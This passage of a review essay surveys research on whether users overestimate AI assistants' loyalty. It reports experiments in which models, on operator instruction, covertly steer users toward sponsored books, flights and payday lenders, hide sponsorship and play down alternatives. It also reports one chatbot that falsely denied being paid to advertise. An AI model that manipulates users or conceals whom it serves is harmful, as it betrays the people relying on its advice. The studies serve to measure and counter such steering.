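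Niszczota and Antoniou asked roughly 1,150 British adults to rate how socially appropriate different ways of splitting £10 were. Half rated splits made by a person, and half rated splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. The model's splits received lower ratings overall, although the most common rating didn't change. People may therefore expect an AI to choose much as a person would and still approve less when it does. But participants earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, so their answers reflect what they thought others would approve of, not what they expected a model to do.

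### Why the result says little about first-person design

He and colleagues did not vary the interface. Participants read a description of the chatbot and its instructions but never exchanged a message with it. GPT-4o answered only with numbers or letters, without "I", warmth or an explanation. The results therefore can't show that first-person design makes people overestimate alignment.

The words "chatbot" and "helpful assistant" may have reminded participants of the friendly assistants they had used elsewhere. But everyone read the same words, so the experiment can't show whether a different description, such as "decision software", would have changed their predictions.

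Other results from the experiment also give little support to the idea that seeing AI as human-like causes the error. Participants who agreed that AI makes decisions the way humans do did not project their own choices noticeably more than others did, and their predictions about GPT-4o were about 8% more accurate.

A direct test would vary the humanlike cues and ask people to predict what the assistant would choose for them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the cues but did not ask directly about shared goals. If "I'd go for the Miramar" makes a traveller think the assistant values quiet as much as they do, the traveller's predictions of which other hotels it would choose should move closer to their own choices.

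### Whether newer models change the picture

He and colleagues accept that people may predict newer models better than GPT-4o, which was more than two years old by late 2026. They expect self-projection to last longer than anthropomorphic projection, because people with different tastes will probably still make different predictions about the same AI, however good it is.

The choice of model already mattered in 2025. He and colleagues gave the same problems to three other models, which differed greatly in how many of 100 tokens they gave away.

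| | Tokens given away | Accuracy of people's prediction (31.7) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.4 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.9 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.0 | 0.12 |

People's prediction was almost exactly right for GPT-4o mini and badly wrong for both Gemini models. Across all nine problems, accuracy was above 0.5 in 5 of the 27 comparisons with these other models. Overestimating alignment is therefore common but not universal. Part of the difficulty for users is that different AI systems can make opposite choices, so no single prediction could have been right for all four models.

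*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) provides the closest evidence from newer models. It studied whether people know which of two AI agents chooses more like them. Unlike in He and colleagues' experiment, the agents had information about each user. In early 2026, 267 American adults chose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. One agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, received a participant's 13 choices. Another received only the written instructions. Both then predicted the participant's choices in 13 new pairs.

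The agent with past choices matched the participant 74% of the time, and the agent with instructions 71%. An agent with no information about the participant still matched 65% of the time, so personal information added only 6 to 9 percentage points. Easy questions, in which one lottery was usually much better, also raised the averages. On the hard questions, the two agents with personal information matched participants 69% and 66% of the time. GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

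The participants also decided which agent should choose for them, with real money at stake. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent, which is not significantly better than guessing. They mostly picked the agent they believed was better, but their beliefs were often wrong. The agents usually differed little, so a wrong pick may not have cost much.

This shows that people can misjudge the alignment of a newer model, but not that they generally overestimate it. Part of the problem was that participants had difficulty describing their own preferences. An agent matched the participant 73% of the time when it followed instructions Claude had written from the participant's past choices, slightly more often than when it followed the participant's own instructions. A traveller who asks for "a nice central hotel" may similarly forget to mention the noise that ruined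 the last trip, then assume the assistant has taken it into account.

Helping to design an agent might strengthen users' assumption that it shares their preferences. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 British people to create agents that would represent their preferences about energy use at home. Each person completed a survey, which Microsoft's Copilot used to write a description of their values, household and attitudes. The participants then corrected the description and tested the agent in an interview of about an hour.

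Most participants came to feel that their agent represented them well, and some felt it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when Fell asked participants and their agents the same questions about five new situations, such as charging an electric car, their answers matched only some of the time. The agents were also more decisive than the participants and more like one another.

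Fell calls participation an "overtrust engine", arguing that people trust an agent they have helped to shape, even when it makes choices they wouldn't. This is plausible, since a description can sound right without predicting particular choices. However, the study had no comparison group that received an agent without helping to design it, so it can't show that participation caused the trust. Many people also have no settled views on energy, so an agent that seems to express a preference well may have helped to create it.

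### Agreeing on the decision and agreeing on the reasons

Eder and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot more when it shared their opinion. But an assistant can recommend what a user wants for reasons the user rejects, or share the user's reasons and recommend something else. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of agreement in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a November 2026 study of 121 people in the United States and Britain.

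The participants first completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other, and saw replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was a choice between attending a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who cared more about friends than about success, the "favoured" decision was to attend the party. All three advisers ended with "So my advice would be to", so the study did not compare first-person wording with other wording.

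| Adviser | Advice to this participant | How often participants preferred the adviser, over all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Matches decision only | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Matches reasons only | Stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people like advice that starts from their own values but offers an alternative. A simpler explanation may be that people looked only at the recommendation and ignored the reasons. Two of the three advisers recommended the favoured decision, and together they received 60% of the choices. If people had ignored the reasons, they would have split evenly between these two advisers, giving each about 30%, which is almost exactly what happened.

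The reasons may also have been hard to tell apart. In an earlier check, readers compared replies that made the same recommendation for different reasons and rated how much the reasons differed at only 3 out of 5 on average. A fairer test of whether people prefer shared reasons or a shared decision would offer just two advisers at a time.

We also don't know whether participants agreed with the favoured decision, because Park and colleagues inferred it from the questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would do. Someone who values friendship highly might still stay home to prepare. The adviser that matched "reasons only" would then have matched their decision too.

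Participants next considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. The adviser that matched both their reasons and their decisions gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that matched only their reasons. Park and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward advisers that also share the user's decisions. Some of the change could have occurred because participants could no longer see which adviser disagreed with the other two. Participants did not clearly prefer any adviser for the new tasks.

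People's willingness to use any adviser depended much more clearly on what the adviser would do. Participants turned down all three advisers 12% of the time when they could only consult one, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both used the same six tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants, while drafting involved different situations.

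The model by He and colleagues predicts that people who overestimate alignment will delegate too much. The refusals in Park and colleagues' study suggest that people also want to keep control, even when an adviser has been built around their own values. This desire could protect them from some of the losses in the model. However, the tasks in the study were hypothetical, and participants did not have to spend extra time or effort when they refused help.

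## Whether users notice when an assistant serves a sponsor

If a hotel has paid to be recommended, an assistant may have to choose between the hotel's interests and the traveller's. This conflict of interest is the most direct test of perceived loyalty, because whom the assistant serves matters only when those interests differ. Without a sponsor, a bad recommendation may just mean that the assistant misjudged the traveller's tastes. Experimenters can create the conflict by choosing which products are sponsored. They then know when the assistant is steering users and can see who follows its recommendations and who notices the steering.

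In these experiments, many people follow the steering and few notice it unless they have a reason to look. Misplaced trust in the assistant may not explain this, because people also overlook paid placement in search results, and steering can work on people who know that the assistant serves a seller.

### Which assistants carry advertising

Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already showing ads in 2023, as Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) noted in *GenAI Advertising*. Google extended ads to AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) in *Just Ask for a Table*.

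OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI reported that ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year and said ads help keep a free version available.

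The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported in October 2026 that OpenAI promises to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers and not to let ads influence them. If OpenAI keeps that promise, a traveller who asks about hotels might see an ad for the Miramar, but the assistant's recommendation would not depend on who had paid.

Most experiments on steering test assistants that let a sponsor's interest shape their recommendations. They don't show that ChatGPT works this way. They are relevant because users can't easily check the promise that sponsors don't influence ChatGPT's recommendations, and because a shop or travel site can build an assistant on the same kind of model and give it different instructions.

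### A chatbot that promotes certain books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two preregistered experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and chose one to receive. (The researchers later found that they couldn't send the e-books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

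A random fifth of the books that participants saw were "sponsored", though most participants did not know this. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books should have been as good as the others on average. Someone who ignored sponsorship and position would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other four groups used a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored.

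For one of these groups, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally, in the catalogue's own words. For the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of those three groups saw "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some books. For another, they told the chatbot to hide its persuasion.

Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero.

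| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The most important finding in the first three rows is that persuasion affected choices far more than the chat format did. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised it by a further 34.4 points. The chat format may still have had some effect, since the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 10 points. The results did not differ significantly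 between the five models.

The experiment had no group with an honest but enthusiastic chatbot. The neutral chatbot used catalogue descriptions, while the persuasive one wrote lively recommendations that often referred to the reader's own tastes. People might follow such recommendations just as readily when no sponsor is involved. The experiment therefore shows that a sponsor can exploit people's readiness to follow advice, but it doesn't show how much of that readiness comes from trusting the assistant's motives.

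Only 22% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books (80% accuracy). The published figures imply that about 12% of search users and 10% of neutral-chatbot users also reported bias. The search users who did were right only 24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so much of their suspicion was probably general rather than prompted by particular books.

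### Labels and concealment

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The labels may still help, because the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points. Even so, more than half of the people who saw the warning and labels chose a sponsored book.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice. A label on a search page identifies a result that the reader can skip, but a label in a chat may accompany a paragraph explaining why this book is perfect for someone who loved the last one. The reader still has to work out that the paragraph is part of the promotion. In some cases, the models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

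A more explicit disclosure may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested one with 1,500 people in Britain, some of whom saw the chatbot's actual instructions to persuade. It found that disclosing the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, though the chatbot was arguing about issues rather than selling anything.

Telling the model to hide its persuasion reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7% and cut the detection score by about half. A company that steered people secretly in this way would still sell more sponsored books than if it listed them first in a neutral chat.

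The models' methods help to explain why people noticed so little. Salvi and colleagues classified how the openly persuasive chatbot described each book and found that it rarely gave provably false praise. It used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, and it linked them to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. It added caveats to the other books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often.

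People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had played down the alternatives. This is a correlation, since the model adapted its tactics to each conversation, but a causal effect is plausible because this kind of bias is hard to see. If an assistant describes the Miramar hotel in three lively sentences and adds that the Central is "fine, though some guests mention noise," the traveller may notice the enthusiasm for the Miramar but has no fair description of the Central for comparison.

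### Whether people stood by their choices

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasive chatbot genuinely convinced people, because those who had merely given in to pressure would have been more likely to take the money.

The same figures suggest that most participants didn't care much which book they got. More than 60% in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much. It is probably easier to steer people's choice of a book they would give up for a dollar than their choice of a honeymoon hotel.

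The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 points among search users, which was not significant, by 3.2 points among users of the neutral chatbot, and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. In the persuasion groups, roughly one in seven of the people who had kept a book changed their mind. If all of them had chosen a sponsored book, that would be about a quarter of those who had kept a sponsored book after using the openly persuasive chatbot without labels.

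The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels. They already knew the chatbot would promote some of the books, so they were probably reacting to something else in the debriefing, perhaps being told that the experiment was about manipulation.

### An earlier experiment with two novels

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in Britain spend up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The participants, who took part in January 2024, then said which one they would want to buy. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to favour one novel for some participants and the other for the rest, but never to lie.

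In one conversation, the participant liked fantasy and crime novels, but the assistant had instructions to favour *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story. It admitted that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy but suggested that something realistic might be a refreshing change. When the participant said they were open to new things, the assistant praised their "adventurous spirit" and recommended *Norwegian Wood* again. A sincere friend might have said much the same, so the steering isn't evident from the conversation alone.

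Werner and colleagues estimate that reversing the steering would have changed the choices of about 36% of participants. This figure compares steering toward a book with steering away from it, unlike the 34-point effect in the later experiment. If a neutral assistant would have produced a result halfway between the two, each kind of steering changed about 18% of choices. The later chatbots would then have had nearly twice as much influence, although the tasks were too different for an exact comparison.

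In the earlier experiment, 61% of participants noticed the steering, and 96% of those correctly named the book the assistant favoured. Participants knew from the start that the assistant acted for a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell certain books. They could also earn £2 for answering the questions about steering correctly, and they had only two books to consider. In the 2026 experiment, only 22% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, probably in part because nobody had given them a reason to expect it.

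The 2026 experiment adds a choice with real consequences, a large catalogue and five newer models. Its search page and neutral chatbot also let researchers separate the effect of the chat format from that of persuasion. Werner and colleagues steered every participant, so they couldn't tell how many people would have suspected an honest assistant.

### How models respond when an operator favours sponsors

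Steering users toward a sponsor works only if the model complies. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* with 23 models acting as assistants on a flight-booking site. The operator, the company that runs the assistant, told each model in hidden instructions to favour certain airlines, though not as a strict rule. The model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much.

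Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to travellers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%), a difference that an individual traveller has no way to see.

Models differed less when the instruction was firmer. In the book experiment, the researchers told the models outright to persuade people, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were not significantly less persuasive than the rest. The smaller gaps may instead reflect the lower stakes, since promoting a randomly chosen book is much less harmful than doubling the price of a flight. But a model's caution under a mild instruction may not protect users from a company that gives a stronger one.

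Wu and colleagues also tested what happened when the traveller had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and on average they left out the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, so a traveller who checked those details would have found nothing wrong.

The concealment rate is uncertain because it depends on another model's judgement. When Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the test and had three models judge the same 1,000 replies, one labelled 5% of them as concealing sponsorship and the other two each labelled about a third.

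A traveller can also give the assistant instructions. Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the flight test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They added one of four short requests to the traveller's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the traveller added | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
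|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which ruled out the sponsored flight because it always cost more. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well, and nobody tested a neutral table without the price rule. It is therefore unclear how much a neutral comparison would help someone choosing a hotel, who may care more about quiet and location than price.

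Asking the assistant to be independent, which comes closest to asking for loyalty, worked least well. Two of the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight about as often with that instruction as without it. Specific instructions seem to protect users better than asking the assistant to be on their side. But people are unlikely to give either kind of instruction unless they already suspect a conflict of interest.

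Operators can also tell the assistant to put the customer first, with mixed results. GPT-4o's rate fell from 45% to 26% under hidden instructions to act only for the customer. Wu and colleagues found that such instructions reduced sponsored recommendations from many models. However, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often, for unclear reasons.

The most worrying result came from a test in which the operator had told the models to promote its sponsors and a user described serious money problems. The sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short, expensive loans. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96% of theirs. The two OpenAI models are several generations old, so newer ones may refuse more often.

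### How people react when they learn about the ads

Tang and colleagues had 179 Americans use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some used an ordinary version, some used a version that worked ads into its answers, and some used a version that also put a small "Sponsored" link under each answer containing an ad. The researchers told everyone that the study was about the chatbot's personality.

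Depending on the version of the chatbot, 67% to 88% of people who got ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer realized that these were ads. One person assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others thought the advertisers' links were references, which made the answers seem better supported. About half of the people whose chatbot had the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it.

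When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated it as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than without ads, and lower when the ads were labelled. With about 30 people per version, these differences are only suggestive. Still, they show how a trust rating could rise while the assistant became less loyal to its users.

When the researchers later asked about advertising directly, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive, and some felt tricked. The questions raised the idea of manipulation, which may have encouraged this reaction. One participant had asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, was told no, and complained in the survey that it had lied. Users therefore cannot rely on an assistant to tell them whom it works for.

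People also react badly when they learn of hidden aims unrelated to ads. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful secret aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. During the conversation, about half saw notices that identified manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. They rated the chatbot as less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned than the others did. Benevolence trust can fall quickly once people know about a hidden aim, at least when they are also told that the chatbot is manipulative.

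Surveys of attitudes to advertising only partly show whom people think chatbots work for. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an exploratory survey of 48 people from April 2025, before ChatGPT carried ads. About 65% considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% considered them acceptable. The most common concern was trust and objectivity. But 56% expected to see such ads within a year, so people can want a chatbot to be neutral without assuming it will stay neutral. The sample was very small, and these questions did not cover whose interests people thought a chatbot already put first.

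### Loyalty or inattention

Participants in the book experiment who scored zero for detecting steering may have believed that the assistant was on their side, never thought about it, or sensed that something was wrong without reporting it. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

People can miss paid placement without believing that the system is loyal to them. Detection rates were 2.9% among search users and 3.6% among users of the neutral chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and presumably few people think of a search page as a friend.

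Users don't have to believe that an assistant is loyal to them to follow its steering, either. Werner and colleagues told participants that the assistant served a seller, and the steering influenced even those who noticed it. In the later experiment, most people who saw "Sponsored" labels also chose a sponsored book. They may have believed that the chatbot had a commercial motive and still found its description useful, much as a shopper may buy what a salesperson recommends. In that case, the steering would have worked partly through competence trust.

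Steering can also be hard to identify, even for someone looking for it. Two researchers who worked with Smith independently labelled manipulative tactics in 100 chatbot replies. Their agreement was only moderate, even though they had more time and more reason to look than a reader choosing a novel.

Some evidence does suggest that people assume good faith. In the book experiment, more chatbot users than search users gave up their book after the debriefing. But most of the chatbot users had also learned that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, which would be unwelcome whatever they had believed before. It is fairer to compare search users with users of the neutral chatbot, since both groups learned only that sponsored books had come first. Those groups differed by just 2 points, which could be due to chance.

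A better test would ask people before the debriefing whose interests they thought the assistant put first. If those who answered "mine" noticed steering less often than equally attentive people who answered "the seller's", their belief that the assistant was loyal to them would be the more likely explanation. None of these steering experiments varied first-person wording, although ChatGPT often presents its product advice as a personal preference. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants an assistant that writes "I'd go for the Miramar" and the other half one that writes "Recommended: Miramar".

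People may expect an assistant to be impartial more than loyal. One of Tang and colleagues' participants saw the chatbot as a source of information, "like a library or school", and felt that ads made it less so. A librarian who secretly took money from publishers would betray that expectation even without claiming to be the reader's friend. An impersonal assistant could betray it too, so removing "I" and the friendly tone might do little to make people more suspicious.

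## What reduces misplaced trust

Companies and regulators can try to reduce misplaced trust by changing an assistant's wording, showing users more evidence about its answers, telling users who pays for the assistant, or making its provider legally responsible for putting users first. Experiments on wording and evidence have mostly found small effects. Laws on humanlike AI mainly require companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which doesn't tell them whether it serves someone else's interests.

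### Rewriting humanlike text

The 350 people who marked humanlike passages for *Dehumanizing Machines* also rewrote the chatbot replies to make them less humanlike. Cheng and colleagues derived 28 methods from these rewrites and from suggestions in 20 earlier papers. The table gives examples of five.

| Method | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| State that the system is an AI | "I can't be benevolent and dictator" | "An AI chatbot cannot be benevolent and dictator" |
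| Remove personal opinions | "My favorite movie is" | "An iconic movie is" |
| Remove "we" | "we can help" | "people can help" |
| Remove claims of physical experience | "I've never seen a homeless person" | "AI tools do not inhabit the physical world" |
| Sound more mechanical | "Keep up the good work and you'll have plenty of cuttings to share" | "Your efficiency means that you may have a surplus of cuttings" |

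Some rewrites only partly work. The new sentence about cuttings still compliments the gardener. Another participant edited a chatbot's claim to have been a teenager between 2008 and 2012, replacing the teenager with "a young AI", which still implies that the chatbot had a youth.

Other rewrites make an answer less humanlike but more misleading. One chatbot reply read, "Maybe corgi? Probably Chihuahua. Jack Russell Terrier maybe?" A participant replaced it with a statement that the three breeds "are all very popular choices of pets in the UK", which removed the hesitant speaker but turned three guesses into a statement of fact. Another participant deleted "I agree that" from a sentence calling Taylor Swift one of the greatest pop artists, leaving nothing to mark the claim as an opinion.

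Participants also added expressions of uncertainty to some replies, usually on subjective topics, with phrases such as "some historians would argue". A designer can't apply all 28 methods at once, because one removes expressions of uncertainty and another adds them. Removing them is riskier, since Kim and colleagues found that first-person expressions of uncertainty made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

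Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the rewrites changed trust or reliance. Of the 11 papers in their review that proposed changes to a system's output, only five tested whether the changes made it seem less human. The closest evidence, from experiments described earlier, is mixed. Replacing "I" with "the system" made no detectable difference to trust, and people entrusted as many points to a plain version of GPT-4o as to a humanlike one. But people found false health information less credible when a chatbot was less conversational. Changing an answer's overall manner therefore seems more promising than replacing "I". To test the rewrites properly, researchers would need to apply them to ordinary answers, some of them wrong, and measure how often people follow the wrong ones.

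### Whether a child's tutor should say "I"

England has unusually detailed rules on humanlike wording in AI products for schools and colleges. In its product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2026), the Department for Education asks developers to avoid statements such as "I think" in products for learners and suggests "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data" instead. It also asks them to avoid names and avatars that suggest a person, and lines such as "You can trust me". It allows exceptions for short, clearly marked role-play, such as when a pupil practises a foreign language.

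These standards are guidance, not law, but schools can use them when choosing products. The department is working with education researchers at the University of Oxford to show what the standards mean in practice, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites examples.

Hills and Henkel asked in their podcast discussion of 19 November 2026 whether human-likeness causes unhealthy relationships with chatbots and whether "I" makes a chatbot seem more human. They cited the experiment with four generations of adults, in which "I" had no overall effect.

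*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed nearly 1,000 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used a more expressive, humanlike voice did not have worse wellbeing at the end than those who used text. How much people used the chatbot and how they perceived it mattered more. The researchers assigned the voice at random but let people decide how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may be a result of loneliness as well as a cause.

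Hills and Henkel acknowledge that both studies involved only adults. A seven-year-old may be less certain than an adult that a tutor has no feelings, and could respond more strongly to "I". The studies therefore give little reason to expect the rule to work, but they don't show that it fails with children.

The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because the English standards include safeguards like those in the maths tutor that Henkel's team built, such as alerting an adult to worrying messages, and add time limits that pupils can't override. Their list of features for developers to avoid includes names, avatars and "I" but, oddly, not a human-sounding voice, the cue that did make the system seem more human in the pronoun experiments.

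### What plainer design costs

When Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their preferences, many said humanlike text was easier to interact with, more natural and more entertaining. Many also worried about manipulation, deception or becoming too dependent, and some called it "creepy". The participants were answering an open question and had just spent 15 minutes looking for human-likeness, so their answers can't show what share of users would prefer a plainer assistant.

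The health-chatbot experiments that Qin and colleagues combined provide stronger evidence that a plainer style has a drawback. In those experiments, a more human style improved users' opinions of the chatbot but had little effect on use. A company might still hesitate to make its assistant plainer if its competitors kept theirs warm.

Plainer text can also be less useful. To make replies less humanlike, participants in *Dehumanizing Machines* removed advice, moral judgements and information that the user had not requested. One deleted a reminder to investigate an accusation thoroughly before drawing conclusions. By the same logic, an editor could delete a suggestion to see a doctor. Participants noticed that even replying to a user seems human, but they kept the replies because a chatbot that didn't respond would be useless.

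Removing cues may also help less over time. One participant marked "Great!" as humanlike, then added that it didn't seem very human because AI systems often start that way by default. If people learn to discount a stock phrase, removing it does little to correct their trust but still takes away a friendly tone that some users enjoyed.

### Showing ten answers instead of one

Chatbots usually give a single, confident answer to a question, which hides the fact that the same model may answer differently if asked again. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether showing several answers at once would make people trust a model less or see it as less human.

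The researchers recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all of them postgraduate students. Each participant considered one question, such as who invented the lightbulb or how to balance work and life. They saw three versions of GPT-4's response: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. After each version, they filled in questionnaires on trust and human-likeness.

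The versions made no significant difference to either. But with 19 people, the experiment was likely to detect only a fairly large effect (*d* of about 0.7). The participants also had little tendency to anthropomorphize initially, which left less to reduce.

Participants' comments suggest that seeing ten answers to the same question can raise or lower trust. One participant who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another said that if the main answer never changed, they wouldn't even check Google. Two thought that varied answers made the model seem more human, because a person asked the same thing ten times would also word the answer differently.

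Agreement between answers is useful evidence only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In the puzzle, the question is whether Keira or Clarissa has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, so the answer must be Clarissa. But eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira, so someone who followed the majority would have been wrong.

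A longer list of answers also lets people choose what they want to hear. One participant who had asked for advice tended to trust ten answers more because "I can always find some information that I really approve of."

Showing users several answers might help more with product recommendations, which often change when someone repeats the question. A traveller who saw the Miramar in only four of ten answers would realize that "I'd go for the Miramar" was not a settled preference. But if the assistant favoured a sponsor, all ten answers might recommend the sponsor's hotel, and the traveller would probably become more confident in the recommendation.

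### Confidence labels and sources

An assistant can instead show how reliable its answer is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several such "factuality indicators" with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes its own assistant.

Each participant studied a screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question concerned a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was correct for some people and wrong for others. One group saw no indicator. The other groups saw one of these:

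- a line of text giving the chatbot's confidence as high or low
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence, such as "Plant experts agree"

Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. The chatbot's stated confidence therefore affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was correct.

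The researchers showed high and low confidence on right and wrong answers alike, so the indicators could not help anyone tell which answers were right. In a real product, a good indicator would show high confidence mainly on correct answers. The effects of confidence and correctness seemed to add together, which implies that a perfectly accurate indicator would have widened the gap between right and wrong answers from about 0.15 points to 0.3, which is still small on a five-point scale.

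None of the indicators significantly changed trust compared with showing no indicator. Trust was slightly higher with the line of text or the source icons than with percentages (*d* of 0.13 and 0.16).

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been correct. After that, the type of indicator made no detectable difference to trust, but participants trusted a chatbot that had been right far more than one that had been wrong (*d* = 1.9). This shows that people will withdraw their trust when they have clear evidence of an error. Indicators can still be useful, because users rarely learn so promptly whether an answer was correct.

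Trust fell more after a wrong answer given with high confidence than after one given with low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers should prefer cautious indicators. But high confidence probably raised trust at the start, so some of the larger fall may be the loss of that extra trust.

People may also misunderstand an indicator. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that", a reading that could cause the overtrust the indicator was meant to prevent.

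Sources have the advantage that people can inspect them, though the interviewees admitted they might not bother when in a hurry. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, 14 said they always verified answers and 39 said they never did. Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health answers found that a verification button reduced trust only among people who clicked it.

The experiment measured people's impressions of a screenshot, not whether they relied on the assistant. Its indicators also concern trust in the assistant's competence. An assistant could be 95% certain that the Miramar is quiet, and be right, but still recommend it because the hotel had paid.

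### What the law requires

By December 2026, the European Union, China and some American states had laws in force on chatbots or humanlike AI services.

| Place | What it covers | Main duties | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI systems that interact directly with people | Make people aware that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
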